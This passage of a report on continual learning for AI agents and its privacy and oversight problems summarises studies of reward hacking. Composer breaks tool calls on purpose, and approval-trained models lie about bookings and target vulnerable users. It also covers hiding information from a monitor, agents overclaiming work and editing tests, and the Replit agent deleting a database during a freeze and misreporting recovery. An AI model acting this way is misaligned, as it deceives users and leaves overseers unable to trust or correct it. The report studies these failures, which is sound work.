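| CASCADE | stored cases | +2.5 | +0.9 | 24.9 | 45.6 |
| Training on the delivered attempt | weights | +5.6 | −0.4 | 37.0 | 44.5 |
| Training on extra attempts | weights | +10.7 | +4.5 | 41.2 | 46.8 |

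About four-fifths of the improvement came from practice rather than from user feedback. When Tan and colleagues removed the feedback and had the frozen model write criteria from the task description alone, the score on unseen research tasks still rose from 21.3 to 37.4. With feedback, it rose to 41.2.

The agent also improved when 80% of its tasks came with misleading comments. After 320 tasks, it scored 29.0 on unseen research tasks, up from 21.3 before training, though an agent that got no feedback reached 28.2. The numerical scores in the feedback stayed accurate, so the test doesn't show what happens when users give high scores to bad work.

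Training on new work can cause catastrophic forgetting, so Tan and colleagues tested general ability on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and following instructions. The average score was 52.9 before training, about 55.2 after training on the research tasks and 52.9 after training on the office tasks. Mathematics scores fell slightly after the office training. On the AIME competition, for example, the score fell from 48.3% to 45.8%, a difference of three answers out of 120. There was no general loss of ability, but none of the benchmarks measures whether a model refuses harmful requests.

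The agent learned to cheat on tasks that asked for a Word document by writing plain text into a file with a .docx name. The simulated user read the text and gave partial credit, although Word couldn't have opened the file properly. In one training run, performance collapsed after about 40 steps. Tan and colleagues then gave a score of zero to any file in an invalid format, and training became stable.

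This kind of practice, like replaying a trace, works only where the harness can copy the workspace, so it suits spreadsheet tasks better than hotel bookings.

### A coding agent trained on its users

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor retrains Composer, its commercial agent for writing and editing code. The developers collect billions of tokens from real use, derive rewards from what users did, and calculate new weights. They then test the new version and release it if it shows no significant decline. Each cycle takes about five hours.

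Developers retrain agents on real use because simulating a programmer is harder than simulating a computer. In a comparison of Composer versions among real users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Small gains like these can add up if a company releases several versions a day.

Composer also learned two forms of reward hacking. In one, it exploited the fact that its developers discarded examples with incorrect tool calls. When it was likely to fail a task, it made a broken call on purpose so that the failure wouldn't count. Suppose it succeeds at a hard task 30% of the time, with a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure. Attempting the task earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a discarded example counts as 0. The developers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

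In the other hack, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. This was harder to recognise because a good assistant also asks when a request is unclear. The developers saw in their monitoring that Composer's rate of editing had fallen steeply, and they changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users want their work done and complain when it isn't. The researchers treat each hack as a bug report. This works for faults that users notice or that show up in a chart. But users would also send fewer dissatisfied messages to an agent that hid its errors well. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, though a flaw in the code it writes may take months to cause trouble.

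### Training on approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when users reward the wrong thing. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained the model on these ratings, then collected new conversations with the updated version.

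In one setting, an agent booked travel with a tool that always returned an error, which the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the agent mentioned the error, so the agent learned to stop mentioning it. Sometimes it said the booking had succeeded. At other times it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

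The other settings concerned personal problems, decisions about risky behaviour, and politics. The model learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted encouragement, and to agree with extreme political views. In each setting, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights.

In these runs, every user rewarded harmful responses, which is unrealistic for people seeking help with a personal problem. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated that setting with only 2% of users rewarding them. The model learned to recognise those users from the conversation and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Targeting users this way earns the most approval, since most users would mark down such encouragement. It also makes the problem hard to find.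 If a company reads 50 random conversations, there is a 36% chance that none involves a user from the 2% (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing in ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total, but it hardly decreased. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the agent stopped lying about bookings and discouraged users from travelling instead. The harmful models often scored about the same as before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

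The model's written reasoning was no more reliable. In it, the model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even though the training hadn't rewarded the reasoning. If a reviewer had asked this model why it encouraged someone to use drugs, it would probably have said that it was acting out of care for that person.

Williams and colleagues simulated all the users and chose settings where they expected trouble, so their experiments don't show how often this behavior occurs in products. They do show that a small group of users can be enough to teach it.

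A milder case occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that flattered users and supported their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. It believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

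OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. The company's checks before release also missed the problem. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval, which was a poor check because the model had been trained partly to please users.

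### When an agent gains by changing its users

Later results are harder to fake than a thumbs-up, but rewarding them gives the agent a reason to influence what happens later. Suppose a travel company rewards its booking agent for having few complaints over the following six months. The agent could earn that reward by making better bookings, but also by driving away demanding travellers or getting the rest used to poor hotels.

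This is a case of auto-induced distributional shift, in which a learning system changes the people or situations it will meet later. Krueger and colleagues, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), separate three questions about the incentive to cause such shifts. The incentive is present if causing the shift would raise the system's performance. It is revealed if the system would learn to cause the shift given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. The system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way in practice. A developer who sees no bad behaviour may have hidden the incentive, or may have a system that lacks the capacity or training to pursue it yet.

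Short-sighted, or "myopic", training can hide the incentive by crediting each action only with its immediate reward. The booking agent then gains nothing by driving away a difficult customer today to avoid a complaint in March. But if the company trains several versions this way and keeps the one with the fewest complaints after six months, it may still select for an agent that drives away difficult customers.

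Behdin and colleagues mention the same effect when they argue for continual learning. A recommendation system changes its users' tastes, so it has to keep learning to serve them. But if it earns more from users with predictable tastes, it may learn to make their tastes more predictable.

Evidence for this in language models is still limited. Williams and colleagues trained models over conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

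### Showing the consequences before asking for a rating

One remedy is to delay the rating until the person knows how things turned out. Waiting for real consequences is slow and can hurt people, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates them. After the agent gives advice, a language model simulates the user's decision and its result. The evaluator sees this result before rating the advice.

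In ordinary training, the evaluator has to guess what will happen, and the agent's own words can influence the guess. A shop assistant that says a television has 8K resolution gets a good rating because the customer expects to receive an 8K television. In RLHS, a program simulates the result without relying on the assistant's claims. Its predictions may be wrong, but the assistant can't make them more favorable by exaggerating.

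Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to advise shoppers. The assistant could see the features of three products, and the simulated shopper had to ask about them. The shopper's real benefit, or utility, was:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the stated requirement
- the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, if the purchase met the requirement

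If the cheapest 8K television cost $800 and the shopper paid $1,000 for a different 8K model, the utility was 0.8. When the evaluator rated the advice immediately, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero. When the evaluator saw the result before rating the advice, both rose.

Then 200 people tried the two kinds of assistant in ten shopping scenarios. They rated the service after deciding and again after learning whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could also return the product, and a return counted as regret.

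| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the result |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the result was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were nearly the same, so a company that collected only those would have thought the two assistants equally good. Training on results also improved honesty on a separate set of tests for invented facts, raising the average score from 0.44 to 0.50. After training on immediate ratings, the score was 0.43.

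The result of each purchase was simple, since the product either had the required feature or didn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events will need more elaborate simulations. For the booking agent, the simulation would have to include the bank's refusal an hour later. If the simulation ended at the confirmation page, the agent would still earn a good rating for saying it had booked a room that the traveller would later lose.

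### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take the opposite approach and keep later results out of the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximise the reward for this step and all later ones:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where γ is again a discount below 1. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It maximises only

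rₜ + aₜ

where aₜ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. The overseer can be a person or a model and can take as long as necessary, but must not use what actually happened afterwards. The agent can still learn to make long plans, as long as each step looks sensible to the overseer. It gains nothing from a step whose only benefit is to set up a trick that the overseer doesn't understand.

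In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a model decide on loan applications without considering nationality. The model first rewrote the application, leaving nationality out, and then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so 70% of the time.

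With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with doubt, then used the tone to decide. The monitor rarely flagged this. With MONA, the later decision didn't affect the reward for the rewriting step, so the model had no incentive to signal nationality to itself. Its decisions matched the biased data less often, but they didn't change when the researchers changed the applicant's nationality.

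In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it wrote tests that were correct but that almost any program would pass. It scored higher than the MONA model on its own tests and lower on a separate set of good ones.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested an approval score based on results. A frozen copy of the model read the rewritten loan application and made the decision, and the rewriting step earned approval if the decision was right. The model soon learned to hide nationality in the tone again, because the frozen copy responded to that cue. They see this as a warning about feedback given in hindsight, including RLHS.

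The two methods address different failures. In the shopping experiment, the assistant told a lie in one step, and the result exposed it. MONA can't prevent that, because an overseer who believes the lie will approve of it. In the loan experiment, the result rewarded decisions based on nationality, so showing it to an evaluator would make the training worse. A company therefore has to decide whether it has more reason to distrust its evaluators' predictions or its measure of success. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to rely on foresight for future systems that people can't fully understand, and to deal with single-step deception by other means.

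An agent trained with MONA misses good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a mistake and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would have given it little approval, so a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it. The researchers accept this loss for powerful future systems, where a harmful plan that nobody understands could be worse than a missed opportunity. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advised better monitoring first.

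Suppose a booking agent's overseer believes that a hotel's website is reliable, but one payment in five fails there after the session ends. Ordinary training on completed stays could teach the agent to book elsewhere, but a MONA agent would keep earning approval for using the site until the overseer learned about the failures. People at the company could read the cancellations, work out the cause and change what they approve. Results would then influence the agent, but only through an explanation that a person had understood. The loan and programming experiments don't test whether this would preserve MONA's protection.

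## What an agent may remember about the people it dealt with

Memory stores and retraining both depend on the trace, and a booking agent's trace holds personal data, including names, addresses, travel dates and anything else a traveller mentions, such as an illness or a divorce. A company that deletes traces quickly protects travellers' privacy, but it may destroy the evidence before anyone knows how the booking turned out.

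### A complaint on day 45

Suppose a company deletes its agent's traces after 30 days. The agent books a hotel for a woman travelling with her mother, who uses a wheelchair. They arrive 44 days later and find that their room is up two flights of stairs. The daughter complains the next day and says she told the agent about the wheelchair. She may be mistaken, the agent may not have told the hotel, or the hotel may have ignored the request.

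The trace would probably have settled the question, but the company deleted it 15 days earlier. A reviewer can now learn only what the company's other records show. The company might have an action log, which lists the agent's tool calls, the values it sent and the results, but not the conversation. Or it might have a pseudonymous record, in which a case number replaces the customer's name and the company separately stores the key that links the two.

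| What survives | What a reviewer can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | whether the daughter asked, and what the agent sent to the hotel | what the hotel's staff did afterwards |
| Action log | whether the agent's booking form included a request for step-free access | if it didn't, whether the daughter had asked for one |
| Case number and outcome code | that this booking led to a complaint about the room, and how common such complaints are | why it happened |
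| Distilled lesson, with its date | whether the agent had a rule about access needs on day 0 | whether it followed the rule |

Early deletion also biases what the company learns. Suppose travellers book anywhere from 1 to 90 days ahead, in equal numbers, and complain the day after they arrive. The company would still have the trace for only the 32% of bookings made up to 29 days ahead, so its reviews would mostly concern last-minute trips.

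Some incidents have taken longer than 45 days to discover. Anthropic found the false murder tip 72 days after its model sent it, and noticed one of its cybersecurity incidents after seven months. Under a 30-day retention limit, both transcripts would have been deleted by then. But they came from tests, and keeping customers' conversations for that long is harder to justify.

### What European privacy law requires

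The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers information about any identifiable living person, including pseudonymous records if the company holds the key. Four of its rules apply directly to reviews.

- Purpose limitation: a company must collect data for a stated purpose and can't reuse it for an incompatible one. Checking the daughter's own booking is close to the original purpose. Retraining a model that serves other customers is further from it and harder to justify.
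- Data minimisation: the company may use only the data that the purpose requires. A review of failed payments needs the bank's refusal code, but not the mother's wheelchair.
- Storage limitation: the company may keep data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR sets no number of days, so the company has to choose a period and be able to defend it.
- Erasure: people can ask the company to delete their data, for example when it no longer needs them. The company can refuse in some cases, such as when it needs the data for a legal claim or another law obliges it to keep them.

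The GDPR therefore didn't force the company to delete the trace on day 30. A company has a reasonable case for keeping traces until shortly after the trip to handle complaints, if it tells travellers it will do so. It has a much weaker case for keeping every trace for years because it might be useful in a future review.

Data-protection authorities have begun to apply these rules to agents. In February 2026, Spain's authority, the AEPD, published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*. According to Lawwwing, a legal technology company, the guidance distinguishes the memory an agent needs to operate from the logs its operator keeps to manage it. Both can contain personal data, but they need different handling.

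NAVEX's *A closer look at Spain's agentic AI and data protection guidance* adds that organisations should catalogue the contents of an agent's memory so that they can search it, erase parts of it and restrict its use. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* explains that, under the guidance, people's rights to see and erase their data extend to memories and logs. The AEPD also treats excessive logging as a risk in itself, so a company can't record everything just in case it proves useful. A company that extends its retention period from 30 days to 90 has to tell the people concerned, according to Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD*.

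Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI* reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, has also warned that lasting memory makes unexpected retention and use of personal data more likely. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has published best practices for agents. They are not binding, but TrustArc's *Best Practices* (2026) links them to the GDPR's rules on purpose, minimisation, accuracy and storage. Accuracy matters for memory too, because an agent that wrongly notes that a customer "often disputes charges" is keeping a false record about a person.

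### When the law requires records

EU law also sets a minimum period for keeping records from "high-risk" AI systems. The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it has certain sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, or is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that sorts job applications is probably high-risk, but an ordinary hotel-booking agent probably is not.

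Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system once it is on the market and check how it operates. Organisations that use such a system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Suppliers have the same minimum, according to RGPD's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*. Both minimums apply unless other law, "in particular" data-protection law, provides otherwise, so the AI Act doesn't simply override the GDPR.

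These articles require logs of relevant events, not complete traces. An action log might be enough to comply, even if it leaves out the conversation in which someone mentions a wheelchair. Keeping the log for six months would cover the complaint on day 45 and the discovery on day 72, but not the incident that surfaced after seven months.

None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them:

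- They apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include recruitment.
- They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.
- A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly after that date.
- Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

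A company that keeps an old recruitment agent unchanged could therefore avoid the logging duty for years. The GDPR already applies to that agent.

### What the model's provider keeps

Most companies run their agents on another firm's model, so they send that firm the agent's context at every step. *PromptPET* (2026), a paper on hiding private details in prompts, points out that the model can't give a useful response without receiving the information. The provider may then keep it for human review or safety checks, even after the user deletes it.

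In 2025, OpenAI's standard terms for developers let it keep inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to check for abuse. A court can extend such a period. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

Some customers can get a zero-retention contract, under which the provider does not store their inputs and outputs after processing them. NAVEX reports that the AEPD recommends such a policy for components like language models. The contract limits only the provider's copy, so the travel company can still keep its own traces, and has to if it wants to review them. But if the provider later discovers a fault in its model, it can't search these customers' sessions for harm the way Anthropic searched its own test transcripts.

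A zero-retention contract also conflicts with letting the provider host the agent's memory, because the provider would have to keep data. The company can instead host the memory itself, or run the model on its own servers. Tablan and colleagues chose Mistral Large for their banking experiment partly because organisations with strict rules about where their data go could run it themselves.

### How often models reveal what they remember

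An agent that keeps a detail about someone may later reveal it to the wrong person. Whether sharing is appropriate depends on the setting, an idea the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity. A doctor needs to know about a person's illness, for example, but a landlord usually doesn't.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025) tested whether models respect this distinction. The study used ten invented people, each with about 147 personal details in memory. The model received all of a person's details and had to write a message for a particular purpose, such as negotiating a lease with a landlord. For an average task, about 7 details were necessary to share and 84 were inappropriate. The scoring left out the rest because reasonable people might disagree about them.

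Each model wrote five messages per task. A detail counted as leaked if it appeared even once in a message where it didn't belong. "Completeness" is the share of necessary details that the model included.

| Model | Details leaked at least once | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
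| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

These figures don't mean that GPT-5 leaked something in a quarter of its messages. They measure how much of a person's private life gets out eventually. If each message has a probability p of revealing a detail, and the messages are independent, the probability that at least one of n messages reveals it is

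1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Rare leaks add up over a long period of use. If each message has an independent 0.5% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak over 200 messages (40 tasks with five messages each) is 63%. With one message per task, GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the details after one task and 9.6% after 40. With five messages per task, it had leaked 25.1% after 40 tasks.

Models often chose the right subject but shared too much about it. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the necessary financial details but also leaked 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. Some leaks had nothing to do with the task. One message to a landlord mentioned the tenant's suspended nursing licence, and one to an emergency room listed a withheld bonus.

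Telling GPT-5 to include only the absolute minimum reduced leaks, but it also left out more necessary details. Letting a Qwen model reason before writing worked better, reducing leaks with almost no loss of completeness. Leaks also rose steadily as the researchers added more inappropriate details to memory, while completeness stayed the same, which is direct evidence for storing less.

The test has weaknesses. GPT-5 decided which details were appropriate and was also one of the models tested. The models wrote single messages without using tools, and all date from 2025 or earlier. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that many of the memories make sense only together, and that much of the published dataset has no labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Some labels may be missing because Mireshghallah and colleagues deliberately left out disputed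 details.

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested commercial products instead. In June and July 2026, they opened free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika and played two invented users with 83 personal details each. The users mentioned these details during ordinary tasks without asking the product to remember them. The researchers then deleted the chat history and checked what remained in the products' lasting memory. On average, 48.9% of the details remained, ranging from 31.3% for Claude to 80.7% for ChatGPT.

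In another test, designed to provoke leaks, Gemini revealed stored details in emails to other people in 31.9% of attempts, so this is not a rate for ordinary use. It rarely revealed identifiers such as account numbers, but it often revealed health problems and family conflicts, which a filter that looks only for names and numbers would miss.

Both experiments covered one user's data at a time, so they don't show how often an agent with a shared memory store would reveal one customer's details to another. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research on agents, lists leakage across sessions among the risks with the least protection. It also finds that no benchmark tests an agent under a single privacy policy across all the kinds of data it uses.

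### Why a lesson is harder to erase than a record

A company erases an ordinary record by looking up the customer's number and deleting what it finds. Even this can fail if copies survive elsewhere. Jarin and colleagues deleted all chats and memories from their accounts, waited 48 hours and asked directly about each detail. They had chosen unusual details to make lucky guesses unlikely. ChatGPT still gave the right answer 26.7% of the time, Copilot 23.8%, Replika 13.4% and Claude 0.6%. Gemini never did, but it revealed 2.9% of the details when the researchers asked in more provocative ways.

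Users can't easily check for themselves. Before the full deletion, direct questions revealed on average 21.2 percentage points more of the details than the memory pages that users can see.

The lessons an agent learns usually don't identify the customers it dealt with. Suppose the agent has learned from twelve bookings that "Hotel Aurora confirms step-free rooms only by phone", and one of the twelve travellers asks the company to erase their data. The company can delete that traveller's trace and keep the lesson unchanged, because the lesson identifies nobody and so the GDPR doesn't cover it.

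Some lessons still identify a person after a model has removed the name. A hotel's staff could recognise a guest from the note "The wheelchair user who stayed on 14 April disputed the bill." A search for names would miss this note, so someone has to judge each lesson in context.

Merging and rewriting notes also spreads a person's data. After Anthropic's "dreaming" has reorganised an agent's notes, a company looking for that data has to search both the old store and the new one. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, earlier versions of a note survive, though developers can redact them. Correcting only the current note leaves the personal detail in the older versions.

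Erasing something from a model's weights is harder still, because the weights hold no separate record of a traveller. Each training example slightly changes many weights, and later examples change the same weights again. The UK's data-protection authority says in draft guidance, quoted by Jarin and colleagues, that erasure "may not be possible without retraining the model" or deleting it. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that try to remove the influence of particular data, but how to do this reliably is still unsolved.

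Frequent updates make retraining more expensive. At Cursor's pace of a new version every five hours, each built on the last, a deletion request that arrives 30 days after the company used someone's data could affect 144 versions. To be sure of removing that data, the company would have to go back to the version before the first of these and repeat all the later training without it. It can do so only if it kept the old weights and the other training data, and keeping the other data raises the same retention problem for the people it came from.

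Training can also weaken privacy without using anyone's personal data. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that training meant only to make a model more helpful could lead it to reveal stored details where they don't belong, such as a family inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that retrains its booking agent therefore needs to retest how the agent handles its memory.

### People who never used the agent

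The mother in the wheelchair never spoke to the booking agent, but its trace records something about her health. Traces also contain information about hotel staff, colleagues copied into emails and strangers named on web pages. These people have rights under the GDPR too. A company that obtains someone's data from a source other than that person generally has to inform them, unless an exception applies, for example because informing them would take disproportionate effort.

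The company will struggle to find traces that mention people other than its customers. It files traces under the customer's name, and a trace may refer to someone else only as "my mother". If the mother asks what the company knows about her, a search for her name will find nothing. The company could reduce the problem by having the agent record the requirement ("step-free room") without saying who needs it or why.

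Leakage tests can also overlook these people. *CIMemories* bases its labels on what the user would be willing to share, so a detail about a relative counts as acceptable if the user would share it. The emails in which Gemini leaked data included the names of family members.

But deleting traces can also harm outsiders. If an agent sends a stranger someone else's invoice, the trace may be the stranger's only proof of where the invoice came from. If the mother asked the company to erase every mention of her wheelchair, her daughter could lose the evidence for her complaint. The company might be able to keep that part of the trace for a legal claim, but would have to restrict who could use it and exclude it from material for new lessons.

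### What each safeguard costs in learning

Rules often lose very little usefulness when they leave out names and account numbers. In the banking experiment, most of the details the rules had to keep describe the bank's products, not its customers. Likewise, "Confirm step-free access with the hotel before booking" keeps everything useful from the complaint. Rules lose more in rare situations, because the details that make a lesson useful may also identify the person. For example, an exact refund amount may match only one transaction.

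Leaving a name out of a message does not always hide what the agent remembers. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that can sometimes infer that a particular memory, such as a pregnancy, was in a model's context, even when the text never mentions it. Keeping the personal detail out of the lesson is safer.

Keeping a separate store for each customer prevents one customer's details from reaching another through memory, but it slows the agent's learning about what customers have in common. In the earlier hotel website example, the agent needed about 30 bookings to see three failed payments. A shared store might record that many in a day, while a separate store for a customer who books four times a year would take seven and a half years.

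A company can store each traveller's preferences separately and keep facts about hotels in a shared store. Anthropic's system lets developers give agents read-only access to an organisation-wide store and full access to each user's own store. An agent then can't copy details of a customer's illness into the shared store by mistake. But a person or another process has to decide which lessons to add to the shared store, so useful ones arrive later.

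Expiry dates work better when they are counted from the outcome rather than from the session. If the company deletes each trace 30 days after the trip, it will still have the evidence for a complaint made the day after arrival. But if bookings are spread evenly from 1 to 90 days ahead, it will keep the average trace for about 75 days instead of 30, and so hold two and a half times as much personal data that an intruder could steal at any moment. To hold less, the company could delete the conversation after 30 days and keep only the action log until after the trip. It could then check whether the agent had requested a step-free room, but not whether the daughter had asked for one.

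Redaction can remove the detail that explains a failure. In an earlier example, a payment failed because the agent typed 41 instead of 14 in the billing address. A tool that blacks out addresses would hide the error. Before redacting the log, the harness could compare what the agent typed with the customer's saved address and record "house number does not match". But this helps only with errors that someone anticipated.

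Another safeguard limits what the agent recalls instead of what the company stores. *HEAMS* (2026), an evaluation of memory systems, includes 729 tasks in which only some stored fields were appropriate to share. One system, MilaMem, ran with and without a gate that let it recall only what the task needed.

| Memory system | Private fields revealed | Helpful responses | Helpful and revealed nothing private |
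|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.2% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| All memories in the context | 50.8% | 94.7% | 29.1% |
| Mem0 | 50.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Letta | 45.5% | 76.3% | 23.2% |
| HippoRAG | 53.3% | 94.8% | 26.8% |
| MilaMem | 35.3% | 74.9% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem with the gate | 16.7% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

The gate cut leaks by more than half but lowered the share of helpful responses by 4.8 percentage points. Every system without a gate gave fewer responses that were both helpful and private than a system with no memory. Even with the gate, MilaMem revealed one private field in six, so a company shouldn't rely on it to protect details the company didn't need to store.

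A provenance log records which sessions each lesson came from. Anthropic's audit log, for example, shows which agent and session produced a memory. Such a log makes erasure more practical, because the company can find the lessons that drew on a traveller's trace and check whether they still hold without it. But the log also connects otherwise anonymous lessons to particular people, so the company has to protect it and eventually delete it too.

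When a trace expires, the harness could replace the link to it with a summary such as "3 failures in 30 attempts, March to May". This records how often the problem occurred without identifying anyone. But a later reviewer could no longer check whether the agent had misunderstood the three failures, so the company should check important lessons against their traces before deleting the traces.

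## Who should conduct the review and approve its lessons

A reviewer has to check each lesson against its trace before the trace expires. The agent is the cheapest reviewer because it already has the whole task in its context. A second model costs more and people cost the most, but each of the three misses different things.

### What agents report about their own work

When an agent finishes a programming task, it writes a summary, and the user often reads nothing else. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 of these summaries from real sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%).

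In a separate set of 339 faulty claims that users had challenged, 69.3% overstated success. One agent repairing a database said its change would make sure certain tables existed. It made the change, but its code skipped every instruction because each one began with a comment. The user found out after restarting the server and seeing the same errors. After challenging a claim, users sent an average of 4.3 further messages before the problem was settled.

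In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler kind of claim. They asked agents to review a set of files small enough to fit in the model's context and to report how they had done it. An agent got credit for a file if it saw even one line found only in that file. The table shows the eight commercial models. Each did 100 reviews except Gemini, which refused three of the five tasks and did 40.

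| Model | Saw every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a full review falsely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 8% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
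| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |

With four open models included, 67.9% of reviews were incomplete, and in 80.4% of those the agent gave the user a misleading account, although nothing in the instructions encouraged it to hide anything. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had seen every file.

Agents also don't reliably report when they have broken rules. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents had to write small programs to a specification, but one of the five tests contradicted it. An agent cheated if it edited the tests or made its program pass the faulty one. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, and they reported the contradiction in 238. Three other models cheated in 264 of 360 attempts and clearly explained the contradiction in only 72 of those 264. In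 a later addition to the experiment, Kimi K3 explained it in 70 of 83 cases and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none of 120. In many of the other reports, the agents correctly stated that all tests passed, so a reviewer who checked only whether each sentence was true would have approved those reports.

Asking a model beforehand what it would do can't replace a review of its actions. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in 200 hypothetical dilemmas, but then cheated in 103 of 120 programming attempts.

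These experiments all concern software or documents, where reviewers can establish what happened from the trace. Users complain about similar problems elsewhere. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies users' accounts of failed delegation, found misreported actions in 10.3% of those accounts. That is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how often agents misreport their work.

### The deleted database

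In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a company that makes programming tools. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes.

When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted running commands without permission and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". But it also told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

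The agent admitted its fault candidly but was wrong about the remedy, which mattered more at that point. An apology can make the rest of a report more convincing than it should be. The agent also said it had panicked, but a model can produce that explanation whether or not anything like panic affected its actions. Replit's chief executive responded with changes that don't depend on the agent's account, including better rollback and separate databases for development and live use.

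### Why agents grade themselves generously

An agent may judge its past actions too kindly even when its record of them is accurate. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same action both as part of the model's own earlier output and in a new conversation, as material from the user. Models tended to rate the action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own earlier output.

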